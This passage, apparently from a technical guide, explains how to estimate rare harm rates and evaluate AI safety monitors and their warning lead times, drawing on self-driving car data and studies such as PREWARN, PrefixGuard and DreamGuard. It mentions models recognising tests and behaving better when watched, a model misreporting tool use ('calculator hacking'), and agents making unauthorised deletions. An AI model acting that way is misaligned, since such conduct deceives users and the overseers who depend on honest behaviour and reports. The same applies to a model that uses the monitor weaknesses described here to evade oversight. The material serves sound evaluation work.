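*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Safer cars would need even more miles for that estimate because there would be fewer deaths to count. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no worse.

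In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher objects that nobody would develop an autonomous car without taking precautions that justify some confidence in it before use. The researcher considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. The objection is fair, but for very rare failures, most of the confidence must then come from the earlier evidence.

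Waymo has since driven almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Its *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The company estimates the difference at 55 crashes, which implies that about 3 occurred where 58 were expected. If the human benchmark is right, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%, allowing for chance in a count of three. But this figure combines deaths with serious injuries. At the national human rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, so a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold, and a single death would leave it far short.

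The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently studied an earlier, smaller part of this record and found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*, preprint). The estimate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). Allowing for chance in that count, the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%, so the finding is fairly secure for ordinary crashes. There were no fatal crashes, but by the rule of three, 50 million miles without a death rule out only rates above 6 deaths per 100 million miles. That limit is more than five times the human rate, so the absence of deaths is almost no evidence that the cars are less deadly than human drivers. Results for single cities are less certain, ranging from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin,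 where the sample was small (AutoGuide, *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*).

More miles would not remove every doubt, because companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of 736 incidents across all companies, so stricter or looser readers could change the result. They could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage but gives no rates.

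The record also covers only the conditions the cars drove in. They stayed off freeways during the IIHS study period, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo says its current cities have no appreciable snow.

### Near misses and stress tests

When harms are too rare to count, evaluators often count *near misses*, events that could have led to harm but did not. For example, an agent might try to delete customer records before the permission system blocks it. If a company has seen one harm for every 50 near misses, it may estimate ten harms from 500 near misses. This works only while the ratio stays the same. A stricter permission system would change the ratio by blocking more attempts and reducing the number of harms.

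Waymo's figures show how much the share of injury crashes that are serious or fatal can differ between two kinds of driver. They imply 183 injury crashes of any severity, against 1,024 for human drivers. About one in 18 of the human crashes would have been serious or fatal, compared with one in 61 for Waymo. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted ten serious or fatal ones, more than three times the actual number. The prediction is too high here, but it could be too low for a system that avoids small mistakes and makes large ones.

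Near misses also need a consistent definition and a count of the runs or miles in which they could have occurred. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles. This rate isn't directly comparable to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, because the incident database includes near misses and software anomalies. Its incidents also come from several jurisdictions, whereas the mileage covers only California.

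A *stress test* deliberately puts the system in difficult situations. To turn the results into a rate of harm, the evaluator must know how common each situation is in use:

rate of harm = Σ (share of runs in the situation) × (harm rate in the situation)

If an agent wrongly deletes records in 5% of bulk-editing tests, and one real run in 1,000 involves such a task, these tasks add 0.005 percentage points to the estimated rate of harm per run. The tests provide only the 5% figure, so the frequency of bulk editing has to be estimated separately. Adding up the contributions from each tested task also leaves out harm in any situation nobody thought to test.

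Stress tests are best at exposing bad systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track. The system crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, which is high enough to reject it without millions of miles of testing. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a system is safe. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will also hold its normal load, but software can pass a stress test and still fail in normal use because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, it fails on particular combinations of events, not under an excess of some measurable stress.

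Language models can also often recognize a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It correctly labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests, and mislabeled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the measured harm rate would be too low.

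### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the evaluator samples from an altered system in which a rare harm is frequent. To correct for the alteration, the evaluator weights each harmful sample by its probability in the original system divided by its probability in the altered one.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a language model gives harmful answers by sampling from a version steered towards them. Suppose the steered model gives 100 harmful answers in 1,000 attempts, and each of these answers is 10,000 times less likely from the original model. The estimated harm rate of the original is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one in 100,000. Sampling the original model directly would take about ten million attempts to produce 100 harmful answers.

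The altered system must be able to produce every kind of harm the original can. If steering brings out only crude insults, the estimate leaves out subtle fraud, and nothing in the sample will reveal the omission. Changing the model's answers also doesn't help the evaluator find rare questions.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the problem of rare questions. A test of 1,000 queries is unlikely to include the one in 100,000 that is most likely to make a model misbehave. But a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so even a query that has failed so far may have, say, a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer. This *elicitation probability* gives the evaluator something to measure before any harm has occurred. The forecast works as follows:

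1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it into the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in big samples behave. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. If the most dangerous query in 100 has p = 0.01% and the most dangerous in 1,000 has p = 0.1%, ln p goes from −9.21 to −6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives −5.18 and then −3.89, so the forecast is 0.56% for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and 2.1% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

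Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. On four Claude models, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. They measured average errors in powers of ten, which the table converts into factors.

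| Quantity forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 | 320 |

The method is clearly better than the log-normal method, but its average error, a factor of 50, is still large. Since 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority with much larger errors must account for much of that average. Many of the probabilities were also tiny, so the errors in percentage points were small. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. This difference matters because underestimates give false reassurance.

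Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts assume that queries in deployment resemble the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model would break this assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not test such changes. They also did not extrapolate over more than three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would rely on a trend that nobody has checked over that range.

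### Predictions checked after release

Williams and colleagues compared predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates OpenAI later measured in use. They took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same grader examined the new model's real conversations. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their predictions before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated the method after the model's release.

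Across 60 pairs of predicted and observed rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and a forecast of no change would probably correlate strongly too. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the no-change forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better. It was more useful for the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it came closer than the no-change forecast on eight.

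The simulation also did better than a stress test, in which OpenAI used a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the rate changed by at least that factor, the stress test correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation on the same kinds of misbehaviour.

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment. They calculate that if the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

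Agreement between the forecast rate and the rate measured after release does not show that either is correct. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are half the true rate. Simulations are also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million.

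### Late, missing and mistaken labels

An evaluator also needs to know which runs ended in harm, but harm may surface late or never. If customers notice only half of all deletions within a month, an evaluator who stops counting after a month will measure only half the true harm rate. Setting a follow-up period in advance and excluding runs that have not yet been followed for that long is safer. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in its count of serious injuries until it obtains the police report, so that count could still rise.

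Some harms have no record of outcomes to use as labels. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, note that AI agents have no history of settled insurance claims yet, so they derive losses from an agent's actions by fixed rules. Experts accepted 295 of 300 of these labels unchanged. That is good agreement, but if yes-or-no harm labels were wrong at a rate of 5 in 300, the errors would outnumber the true harms in the invented deployment by about eight to one.

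Model judges cause the same trouble. Suppose a judge labels 90% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless runs as harmful. In the deployment of 100,000 runs, it applies that label to 180 harmful runs and 998 harmless ones. If its errors are unrelated to the monitor's, the monitor will have flagged only 164 of these 1,178 runs, so the monitor's measured recall will be 14% instead of 80%. Errors that the judge and the monitor share raise measured recall instead. If the judge misses exactly the 40 harms that the monitor missed and makes no other mistakes, measured recall is 100%. Human labels on a random sample can correct for a judge's errors, as they do in prediction-powered monitoring.

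The most common distortion comes from reviewing only flagged runs. Reviewers of the 2,156 alarms find 160 harms and nobody checks the other runs, so measured recall is 100%. If customers later complain about ten of the missed harms, measured recall falls only to 94% (160 of 170). Medical researchers call this *verification bias* when only patients who test positive get the examination that would reveal the disease.

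### Auditing runs that raised no alarm

The company can correct this bias by checking some of the 97,844 runs without an alarm, 40 of which were harmful. But a random audit of 2,000 of these runs would find 0.8 harms on average and has a 44% chance of finding none. If it found none, the rule of three implies that up to 0.15% of the unflagged runs, or about 147, could still be harmful, so recall could be as low as 160/307, or 52%.

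The company can do better by checking suspicious runs more often, as long as it knows each run's probability of selection. Each harm found counts as one divided by that probability, which is the same correction used for cancelled runs. The monitor rated 90,000 of the unflagged runs at 0.01% and 7,844 at 0.5%, and these groups contain 18 and 22 of the missed harms. If auditors check 1,500 runs from the first group and 500 from the second, a harm found in the first group counts as 60 harms and one in the second as about 16. The estimate is right on average even if the monitor's ratings are poor.

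| Audit of 2,000 unflagged runs | Harms found on average | Standard error of the estimate of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8 | 44 |
| 1,000 from each rating group | 3.0 | 42 |
| 1,500 rated 0.01%, 500 rated 0.5% | 1.7 | 37 |
| 2,000 of the 4,000 runs that deleted records | 20 | 6 |

Sampling by the monitor's own score improves the estimate only modestly, because nearly half of the missed harms are in the group it rates safest. The 1,500/500 split estimates recall more precisely than the split that finds the most harms, but the latter suits a team that wants examples to learn from.

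Information that the monitor doesn't use can help much more. In the last row's hypothetical case, only 4,000 of the unflagged runs deleted any records, according to the logs. The harm is an unauthorized deletion, so all 40 harms must be among these runs. Checking half of them finds 20 harms on average, each of which counts as two, and puts recall between about 75% and 85%. The auditors should not see the monitor's ratings, which could influence their verdicts.

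This design depends on the logs recording every deletion. Moving 200 of the checks to the other 93,844 runs would hardly test that assumption, because finding no harm in 200 runs would still be consistent with a harm rate as high as 1.5%, or about 1,400 missed harms. The company would learn more by deleting dummy records through every tool the agent can use and checking that each deletion appears in the logs.

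## Warning lead time and how it is measured

Recall counts alarms raised at any time, even after harm has begun. *Lead time* is the time from the alarm to the onset of harm, measured in seconds, steps or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model generates one by one). If an agent starts deleting customer records at step 17, an alarm at step 12 has a lead time of 5 steps, and an alarm at step 19 has a lead time of −2 steps.

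In the invented deployment of 100,000 runs, 120 of the 160 alarms on harmful runs come before the onset:

| Harmful runs | Number | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm before the onset | 120 | 60% |
| Alarm at or after the onset | 40 | 20% |
| No alarm | 40 | 20% |

Suppose a company's monitor catches 80% of harmful runs, and in 75% of those runs the alarm comes before the harm begins. The monitor then gives early warning of 60% of harmful runs. The company could truthfully report any of these figures, but only the 60% reflects both missed runs and late alarms.

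Late alarms still have some value. An alarm at step 19 may stop the agent after 50 deletions instead of 5,000, and the company can use a verdict on the finished run to identify which records to restore. But classifying a finished run, detecting harm under way and warning before it starts are different tasks, and a monitor that does one of them very well can still fail at the others.

### PREWARN: alarms scored against the onset

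PREWARN is an evaluation protocol that scores these three tasks separately. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, designed it for any failure of a language model that begins at an identifiable token. It works as follows:

1. Label which outputs fail and where each failure begins.
2. On validation data, find the lowest threshold that keeps a chosen error within a budget, such as alarms on at most 5% of healthy outputs.
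3. Run the monitor on separate test data with that threshold.
4. Compare the alarms with the onset.

Fixing the threshold beforehand matters because a lower threshold produces earlier alarms but also more false ones. Two monitors' lead times are comparable only if their false-alarm rates are similar.

De Negri and colleagues tested the protocol on repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the maximum length, here 4,096 tokens. They collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three small open models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked its marks in the test data. The main monitors were *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations at one layer as it generates each token. The researchers trained the probes to respond from 256 tokens before a loop began.

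On Apertus, a probe's AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but its *warning coverage*, the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that it flagged, was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. AUROC did not reflect this difference because it used only each response's highest token score, which usually came from deep inside the loop. When the researchers kept only that token, almost all early warnings disappeared and AUROC stayed the same.

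Response length made AUROC even less informative. A rule that flags only the last token of any response that reaches the length limit had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, although its alarm typically came 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop began. Even random scores had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90, because looping responses always run to the limit and each extra token is another chance of a high score.

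PREWARN also uses random alarms as its baseline for timing. They flag each token with the same small probability, set to meet the same false-alarm budget. If failures tend to begin late in a response, even random alarms will often precede them, so only a monitor's improvement over this baseline is evidence that it can predict failures. The table gives the share of first alarms that came before the onset at a 5% budget. The adapters in the fifth column are small trainable additions to the model's layers. They make an approaching loop easier for the probe to detect but require extra computation.

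| Model | Random alarms | Best untrained rule | Probe | Probe with adapters | Median lead of the probe without adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 25% | 30% | 66% | 72% | 172 tokens |
| Llama | 34% | 36% | 59% | 58% | 137 tokens |
| Mistral | 17% | 20% | 26% | 39% | −108 tokens |

These shares exclude looping responses that triggered no alarm. This hardly affects the results for the probes, which flagged at least 99% of loops, but it has a larger effect on those for random alarms, which flagged only about a third.

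The probes gave early warning on Apertus and Llama. On Mistral they detected nearly every loop, but usually after it had started. They flagged tokens just before a loop about as often as tokens much earlier, so they gave no clear sign that a loop was coming. The best untrained rules, which measured how repetitive the text had been so far, barely beat random alarms because a loop adds no repetition until it has completed its first cycle.

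Warning coverage can also be misleading on its own. On Apertus, adding adapters at the same layer raised coverage from 19% to 52%, but the share of first alarms before the onset rose only from 66% to 70%. Many of the extra flags came long before the loop, where the share of flagged tokens rose from 6% to 35%. De Negri and colleagues suggest that the probe may recognize early on that a response will go wrong, or that it may partly respond to how long the response has become. On Llama, they found that the probe flagged long healthy responses at a similar rate, which fits the second explanation.

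The share of first alarms that came before the onset also fell on programming and medical prompts from sources not used in training, to 20% for the Llama probe and 12% for the Mistral probe. The false alarm rate on these prompts fell below 1%, so the fixed threshold was stricter than the 5% budget required, which may explain part of the drop.

Repetition loops are a convenient failure to test on because they are common and have a fairly clear beginning. On Apertus and Llama, most healthy responses have already ended by the time a loop typically begins, so position in the text is itself a clue. This link with length is unusual, and AUROC may therefore be more informative about other failures than it was here. Loops also waste tokens gradually, so a late alarm still prevents most of the waste. If an agent deletes a database with one command, an alarm after that command is too late. De Negri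 and colleagues have not yet applied PREWARN to harmful content or tested whether acting on a warning prevents the loop.

### PrefixGuard: lead counted from the end of the run

Most records of agent runs show only whether the run succeeded, not when a failure began. Huang and colleagues therefore measure the lead time of their failure monitor, PrefixGuard, from the alarm to the end of the run, as a share of the run's length. In one of their examples, an agent fails to restore a customer's picture messaging because it never changes the phone's network mode. The alarm comes at step 13 of 20, so the lead is 7/20, or 35%. This measure suits failures of this kind because it needs no onset label, and nobody can say at which step an omission began.

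Huang and colleagues set the threshold for a false alarm rate of at most 10% on successful runs. Actual rates on the test data ranged from about 7% to 13%. Recall counted only alarms before the final step and, averaged over horizons, was between 56% and 93% on the four benchmarks.

The prediction horizon had a large effect on lead time. The next table compares monitors trained to predict failure within three steps with monitors trained to predict failure at any later point. Missed runs count as a lead time of zero.

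| Benchmark | Recall, three steps | Average lead, three steps | Recall, any later point | Average lead, any later point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 100% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

The longer horizon gave much earlier alarms on all four benchmarks but somewhat lower recall on three of them. On τ²-Bench, the three-step monitor caught nearly every failure, so an operator who can respond within one step may reasonably prefer it there.

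A monitor's lead can be longer than its prediction horizon. On TerminalBench, the three-step monitor had an average lead of 22%, or about eight steps in a run of average length. An alarm eight steps before the end is wrong as a prediction of failure within three steps, but it has a longer lead than a correct alarm.

A detector can also have high recall but give little warning. A simple anomaly detector that Huang and colleagues used for comparison raised an alarm on every failed run in three of the benchmarks. Its average lead was only 4% to 8%, so its alarms typically came just before the run ended.

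The main weakness of measuring lead time from the end of a run is that the harm may occur much earlier. Suppose an agent deletes the records at step 5 of a 20-step run and then spends 15 steps writing a report. An alarm at step 10 has a lead of 50% by PrefixGuard's measure, but it comes five steps after the deletion. The lead would also change with the length of the report, even if the deletion were the same.

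### DreamGuard: steps before the first hazardous action

DreamGuard checks each action an agent proposes before it is carried out, and can hold or block it. It keeps a compact summary of the run so far and predicts the state the action would lead to. From this prediction it estimates both the immediate hazard and the risk that has built up over several steps. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the *first hazard step* as the earliest proposed action that would cause concrete harm if executed. Its main timing measure is the share of unsafe runs in which the guard intervenes before that step.

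On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which steps that look harmless individually add up to a violation, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazard step in 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. These are good results, but the test was small. All the detection and false-alarm percentages that Lin and colleagues report for SafetyDrift are multiples of 1/27, so 96.3% probably means 26 of 27 unsafe runs, a result compatible with a true rate from about 81% to nearly 100%. Two competing guards scored 87.1%, which matches 27 of 31 runs but no whole number out of 27, so the comparison may not use exactly the same runs.

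DreamGuard performed much worse on ASSE-Security, a benchmark of data leaks, credential abuse and similar hazards. It raised an alarm at some point in 77.2% of unsafe runs, but before the first hazard step in only 34.8%. One reason may be that Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated the guard on SafetyDrift. Another is that many hazards in ASSE-Security appear without earlier warning signs. No monitor can give early warning if an attacker's instruction appears only at the final step.

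For such hazards, the timing measure is stricter than necessary. DreamGuard acts before the agent executes an action, so blocking the hazardous action itself is early enough. Lin and colleagues illustrate long-term risk with a run in which the guard lets the early steps pass and intervenes at the first hazard step. This successful intervention would count as a failure under their own timing measure. A monitor that reads the logs afterwards, or has to wait for a person, would need a positive lead in the same situation.

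Lin and colleagues also report how many steps early the guard intervened, with an average of 3.63 on SafetyDrift. They define this average over only the runs in which the guard intervened before the first hazard step. Each of those runs has a lead of at least one step, so the average cannot be below one. Yet they report 0.61 for ASSE-Security and lower values for two other benchmarks, which makes sense only if missed runs count as zero. If so, the successful warnings on ASSE-Security came an average of about 1.75 steps early (0.61/0.348).

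### What an average lead hides

Suppose two monitors with the same false-alarm rate watch ten runs that end in harm. Monitor A warns of two of the harms, each 20 steps ahead, while Monitor B warns of eight, each five steps ahead.

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of successful warnings | 20 steps | 5 steps |
| Average lead with misses as zero | 4 steps | 4 steps |
| Harms with at least 3 steps' warning | 20% | 80% |
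| Harms with at least 10 steps' warning | 20% | 0% |

Averaged over successful warnings only, A's lead time is four times B's, although A misses most harms. If misses count as zero, the two averages are equal. Neither average shows which estimator suits a particular operator, because that depends on how much time the operator needs to respond. B is better for an operator who needs three steps, and A is better for one who needs ten.

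PREWARN's median lead also covers only failures that raised an alarm, so De Negri and colleagues read it together with the detection rate. In their results table, they compare timing only among monitors that caught at least 90% of loops. Without such a rule, raising a monitor's threshold until it catches only the most obvious cases could improve its average lead.

An alarm at step one is a different problem. It earns the longest possible lead, whether the monitor noticed something or simply raises alarms at the start of most runs. Lin and colleagues provide a good illustration in their tests of incomplete versions of DreamGuard on ASSE-Security:

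| Version | False-alarm rate | Unsafe runs with early intervention | Average steps early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9.8% | 34.8% | 0.61 |
| Without the first training stage | 92.0% | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Without memory of earlier steps | 73.7% | 61.7% | 1.16 |

Both incomplete versions score nearly twice as well on lead time, but they would interrupt most safe runs. This is another reason to compare lead times only at similar false-alarm rates.

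Even with a limit on false alarms, a monitor may recognize a difficult task instead of a developing failure. Every task in Huang and colleagues' test set also occurs in the training set, so a monitor could learn which tasks usually fail and raise an alarm before the agent has done anything wrong. Such an alarm can be useful, for instance if the operator gives the agent fewer permissions for that task. But it does not indicate which attempts will fail, and it may not work for new tasks, on which Huang and colleagues have not tested PrefixGuard.

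An evaluator can tell whether a monitor is responding to the task or to something specific to the run by having the agent attempt each task several times. The monitor is responding to the task if it raises an alarm at step one on every attempt, and to the run if it does so mainly on attempts that later end in harm. In a related check, PREWARN tested whether flags became more frequent as the onset approached. They did on Apertus and Llama, but not on Mistral.

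Very early alarms are especially suspect if the evidence of failure usually comes late. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, asked three language models to rate how relevant each turn of a failed dialogue or agent run was to the failure. On five benchmarks, only 5% to 11% of turns had a high average rating, and the first of these came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through the run. A monitor that waits for such evidence would therefore have, on average, only 16% to 41% of the run left. These figures are only a rough guide, because the models rated complete runs and a trained monitor may detect weaker signs earlier.

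Baidya and colleagues let the operator decide how long to wait. Their stopping rule maximizes

α × accuracy − (1 − α) × delay

where α is a number between 0 and 1. A higher α puts more weight on a correct verdict and should lead to later alarms. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the delay counts from the start of the run. The formula gives no special penalty for waiting one step too long, which is exactly when a warning loses most of its value.

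Researchers also disagree about whether an alarm before the onset should count. De Negri and colleagues describe three conventions used in other evaluations of text monitors. One gives an alarm before the first unsafe sentence the same credit as an alarm within it, and another gives the earlier alarm no credit. A third, used for detectors of made-up claims, counts an alarm before the onset as a miss. That makes sense for a detector, since nothing was wrong when the alarm came, but it would penalize a successful early warning.

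### Scoring at a fixed lead

*Fixed-lead scoring* reports the share of all harmful runs in which the monitor raised an alarm at least a given number of steps before the onset, rather than an average. The last two rows of the table for monitors A and B are such scores. The evaluator chooses the lead according to how long a response takes and reports the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Plotting the share for every possible lead shows the result for operators who need different amounts of warning.

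Some harms happen too early for any monitor to warn of them in time, as when an agent deletes records at step 2 and the required lead is three steps. Such runs should stay in the total, because the operator suffers those harms too, but the evaluator should report how many there are. If 15% of harms occur within the first three steps, the best possible score at a lead of three steps is 85%.

Fixed-lead scoring can also set a maximum lead time. In seizure prediction, researchers specify a period that must pass after the alarm, to leave time to prepare, and a second period in which the seizure must then occur. With a minimum of three steps and a maximum of ten, an alarm at step 12 would count as a warning of a deletion at step 17, but one at step 1 would not. A maximum makes sense if the alarm is meant to signal that harm is close. It would unfairly penalize an estimator that predicts harm at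 any point in the rest of the run, because its early alarm may be correct.

Scoring the estimates themselves at a fixed lead takes more care, because harmless runs have no onset to count back from and scoring only the harmful ones would recreate the forecaster's dilemma. Evaluators can instead match runs by step. For a lead of three steps and a harm that begins at step 17, they compare the estimate at step 14 with the step-14 estimates from harmless runs of the same task that are still in progress. This shows whether the monitor could distinguish the harmful run from the harmless ones at that step, and it removes the advantage that a longer run gives to random scores.

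A simpler alternative is to fix how much of the run the forecaster sees. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for AI training runs in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They showed forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 runs and asked for predictions at eight later points, from 30% to 100% of the planned length, so nobody could improve a forecast by waiting. The best language models predicted smooth curves well, with 66% less error than repeating the last value, but no method reliably identified the runs that would later fail. Training runs differ from deployed agents in many ways, including that their planned length is known at the start. For an agent, the evaluator would have to fix a number of steps instead.

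### Measures from the prediction of machine failures

Engineers who estimate how long a machine part will last want to know when the first warning came and whether their estimates became more accurate as failure approached. Saxena and colleagues defined two measures for this purpose.

The *prognostic horizon* is the time between the first sufficiently accurate prediction and the failure. A prediction is sufficiently accurate if the predicted failure time is within a fixed margin of the true one, with the margin set by a number α. *Alpha-lambda accuracy* checks the prediction at a chosen point λ on a scale from the first prediction (λ = 0) to the failure (λ = 1). The predicted remaining life must be within a fraction α of the true remaining life, so the permitted error shrinks as failure approaches.

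In this invented example, a part fails at hour 100, the first prediction comes at hour 20, and α is 10%:

| Hour | λ | Predicted failure | Remaining life, predicted and true | Within 10 hours of the true failure | Within 10% of the true remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 130 | 110 and 80 | no | no |
| 40 | 0.25 | 118 | 78 and 60 | no | no |
| 60 | 0.5 | 108 | 48 and 40 | yes | no |
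| 80 | 0.75 | 103 | 23 and 20 | yes | no |
| 90 | 0.875 | 100.5 | 10.5 and 10 | yes | yes |

The prognostic horizon is 40 hours, because the prediction at hour 60 is the first within the margin. But the predictions fail the alpha-lambda accuracy test at the halfway point and pass only at hour 90. An engineer who needs a few days to order a part may care mostly about the prognostic horizon, while one deciding whether to run the machine for another shift needs the stricter alpha-lambda test. If the estimator outputs a probability distribution, both measures require a minimum share of the probability to lie within the margin.

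AI monitors rarely meet the conditions for using these measures directly. Most estimate whether harm will occur, not when. Most agent runs also have no true time of failure because they never end in harm, whereas every machine part eventually wears out. The measures would need a separate limit on false alarms, because they exclude the estimator's predictions for harmless runs.

The idea of checking accuracy over time carries over to warning lead time. An evaluator could record both the first step at which the estimate crosses the threshold and the step from which it stays above the threshold until the harm begins. If an estimate rises above the threshold at step 1, drops below it at step 2 and rises again at step 16, the usual lead time for harm at step 17 is 16 steps, but the lasting signal came only one step ahead. PREWARN has an option with a similar purpose, which raises an alarm only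 after several consecutive flags.

### When the onset is in dispute

All these measures except PrefixGuard's depend on when harm begins, and reasonable people can disagree about that. Suppose an alarm comes at step 15 of a run in which an agent deletes the wrong records:

| Possible onset | Step | Lead of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads the request | 10 | −5 |
| Agent selects the wrong records | 14 | −1 |
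| Agent deletes the first record | 17 | 2 |
| Customer notices | 25 | 10 |

The company defined the harm event as the deletion, so the onset is step 17 and the lead is two steps. A vendor who treated the customer's complaint as the onset could claim a lead of ten steps for the same alarm. The misreading at step 10 is an error but not yet a harm, because the agent could still correct itself.

For other purposes, the error may be the better choice of onset. To identify when a web agent goes off track, *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the first critical error that the agent never corrects and that is associated with the final failure. Any alarm before that error counts as premature, so a monitor gets no credit for flagging a run that is still going well. But whether an error is the onset depends on what the agent does later, such as whether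 it notices that it misread something, so even a perfect reader of the log could not be sure at the time.

Annotators also disagree about the exact step even when they use the same definition. Pan and colleagues compared a language model's choice of the critical error with human labels on 150 runs, and 80% of its choices were within one step of the human label. For DreamGuard, Lin and colleagues had two people independently mark the first hazard step on three benchmarks. The two agreed exactly in 80% to 88% of cases and within one step in 90% to 95%. Agreement was lowest on ASSE-Security, where they were more than one step apart in about one case in ten. Successful warnings there came about 1.75 steps early on average, so moving the label a step or two earlier could turn many of them into failures. Lin and colleagues had the disagreements resolved before scoring and excluded runs without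 a clear first hazard step, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the hardest cases.

Errors in the onset label can also systematically favour the monitor. On Apertus, Claude placed ten of 139 loop onsets between 380 and 1,250 tokens later than the human reviewers did. An alarm between the two positions comes after the loop has begun, but counts as an early warning under Claude's label. Using the human labels lowered warning coverage on Apertus by up to five percentage points on familiar types of prompts and up to twelve on new ones. De Negri and colleagues put the onset at the first token of the first cycle, before any repetition is visible. They acknowledge that placing it later would lengthen every lead time.

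Medicine has a well-known example of how much the choice can matter. The Epic Sepsis Model is software that hospitals have used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to De Negri and colleagues, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues evaluated it in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) and found that its AUROC depended heavily on which predictions they included:

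| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before clinicians first responded to a possible infection | 0.47 |

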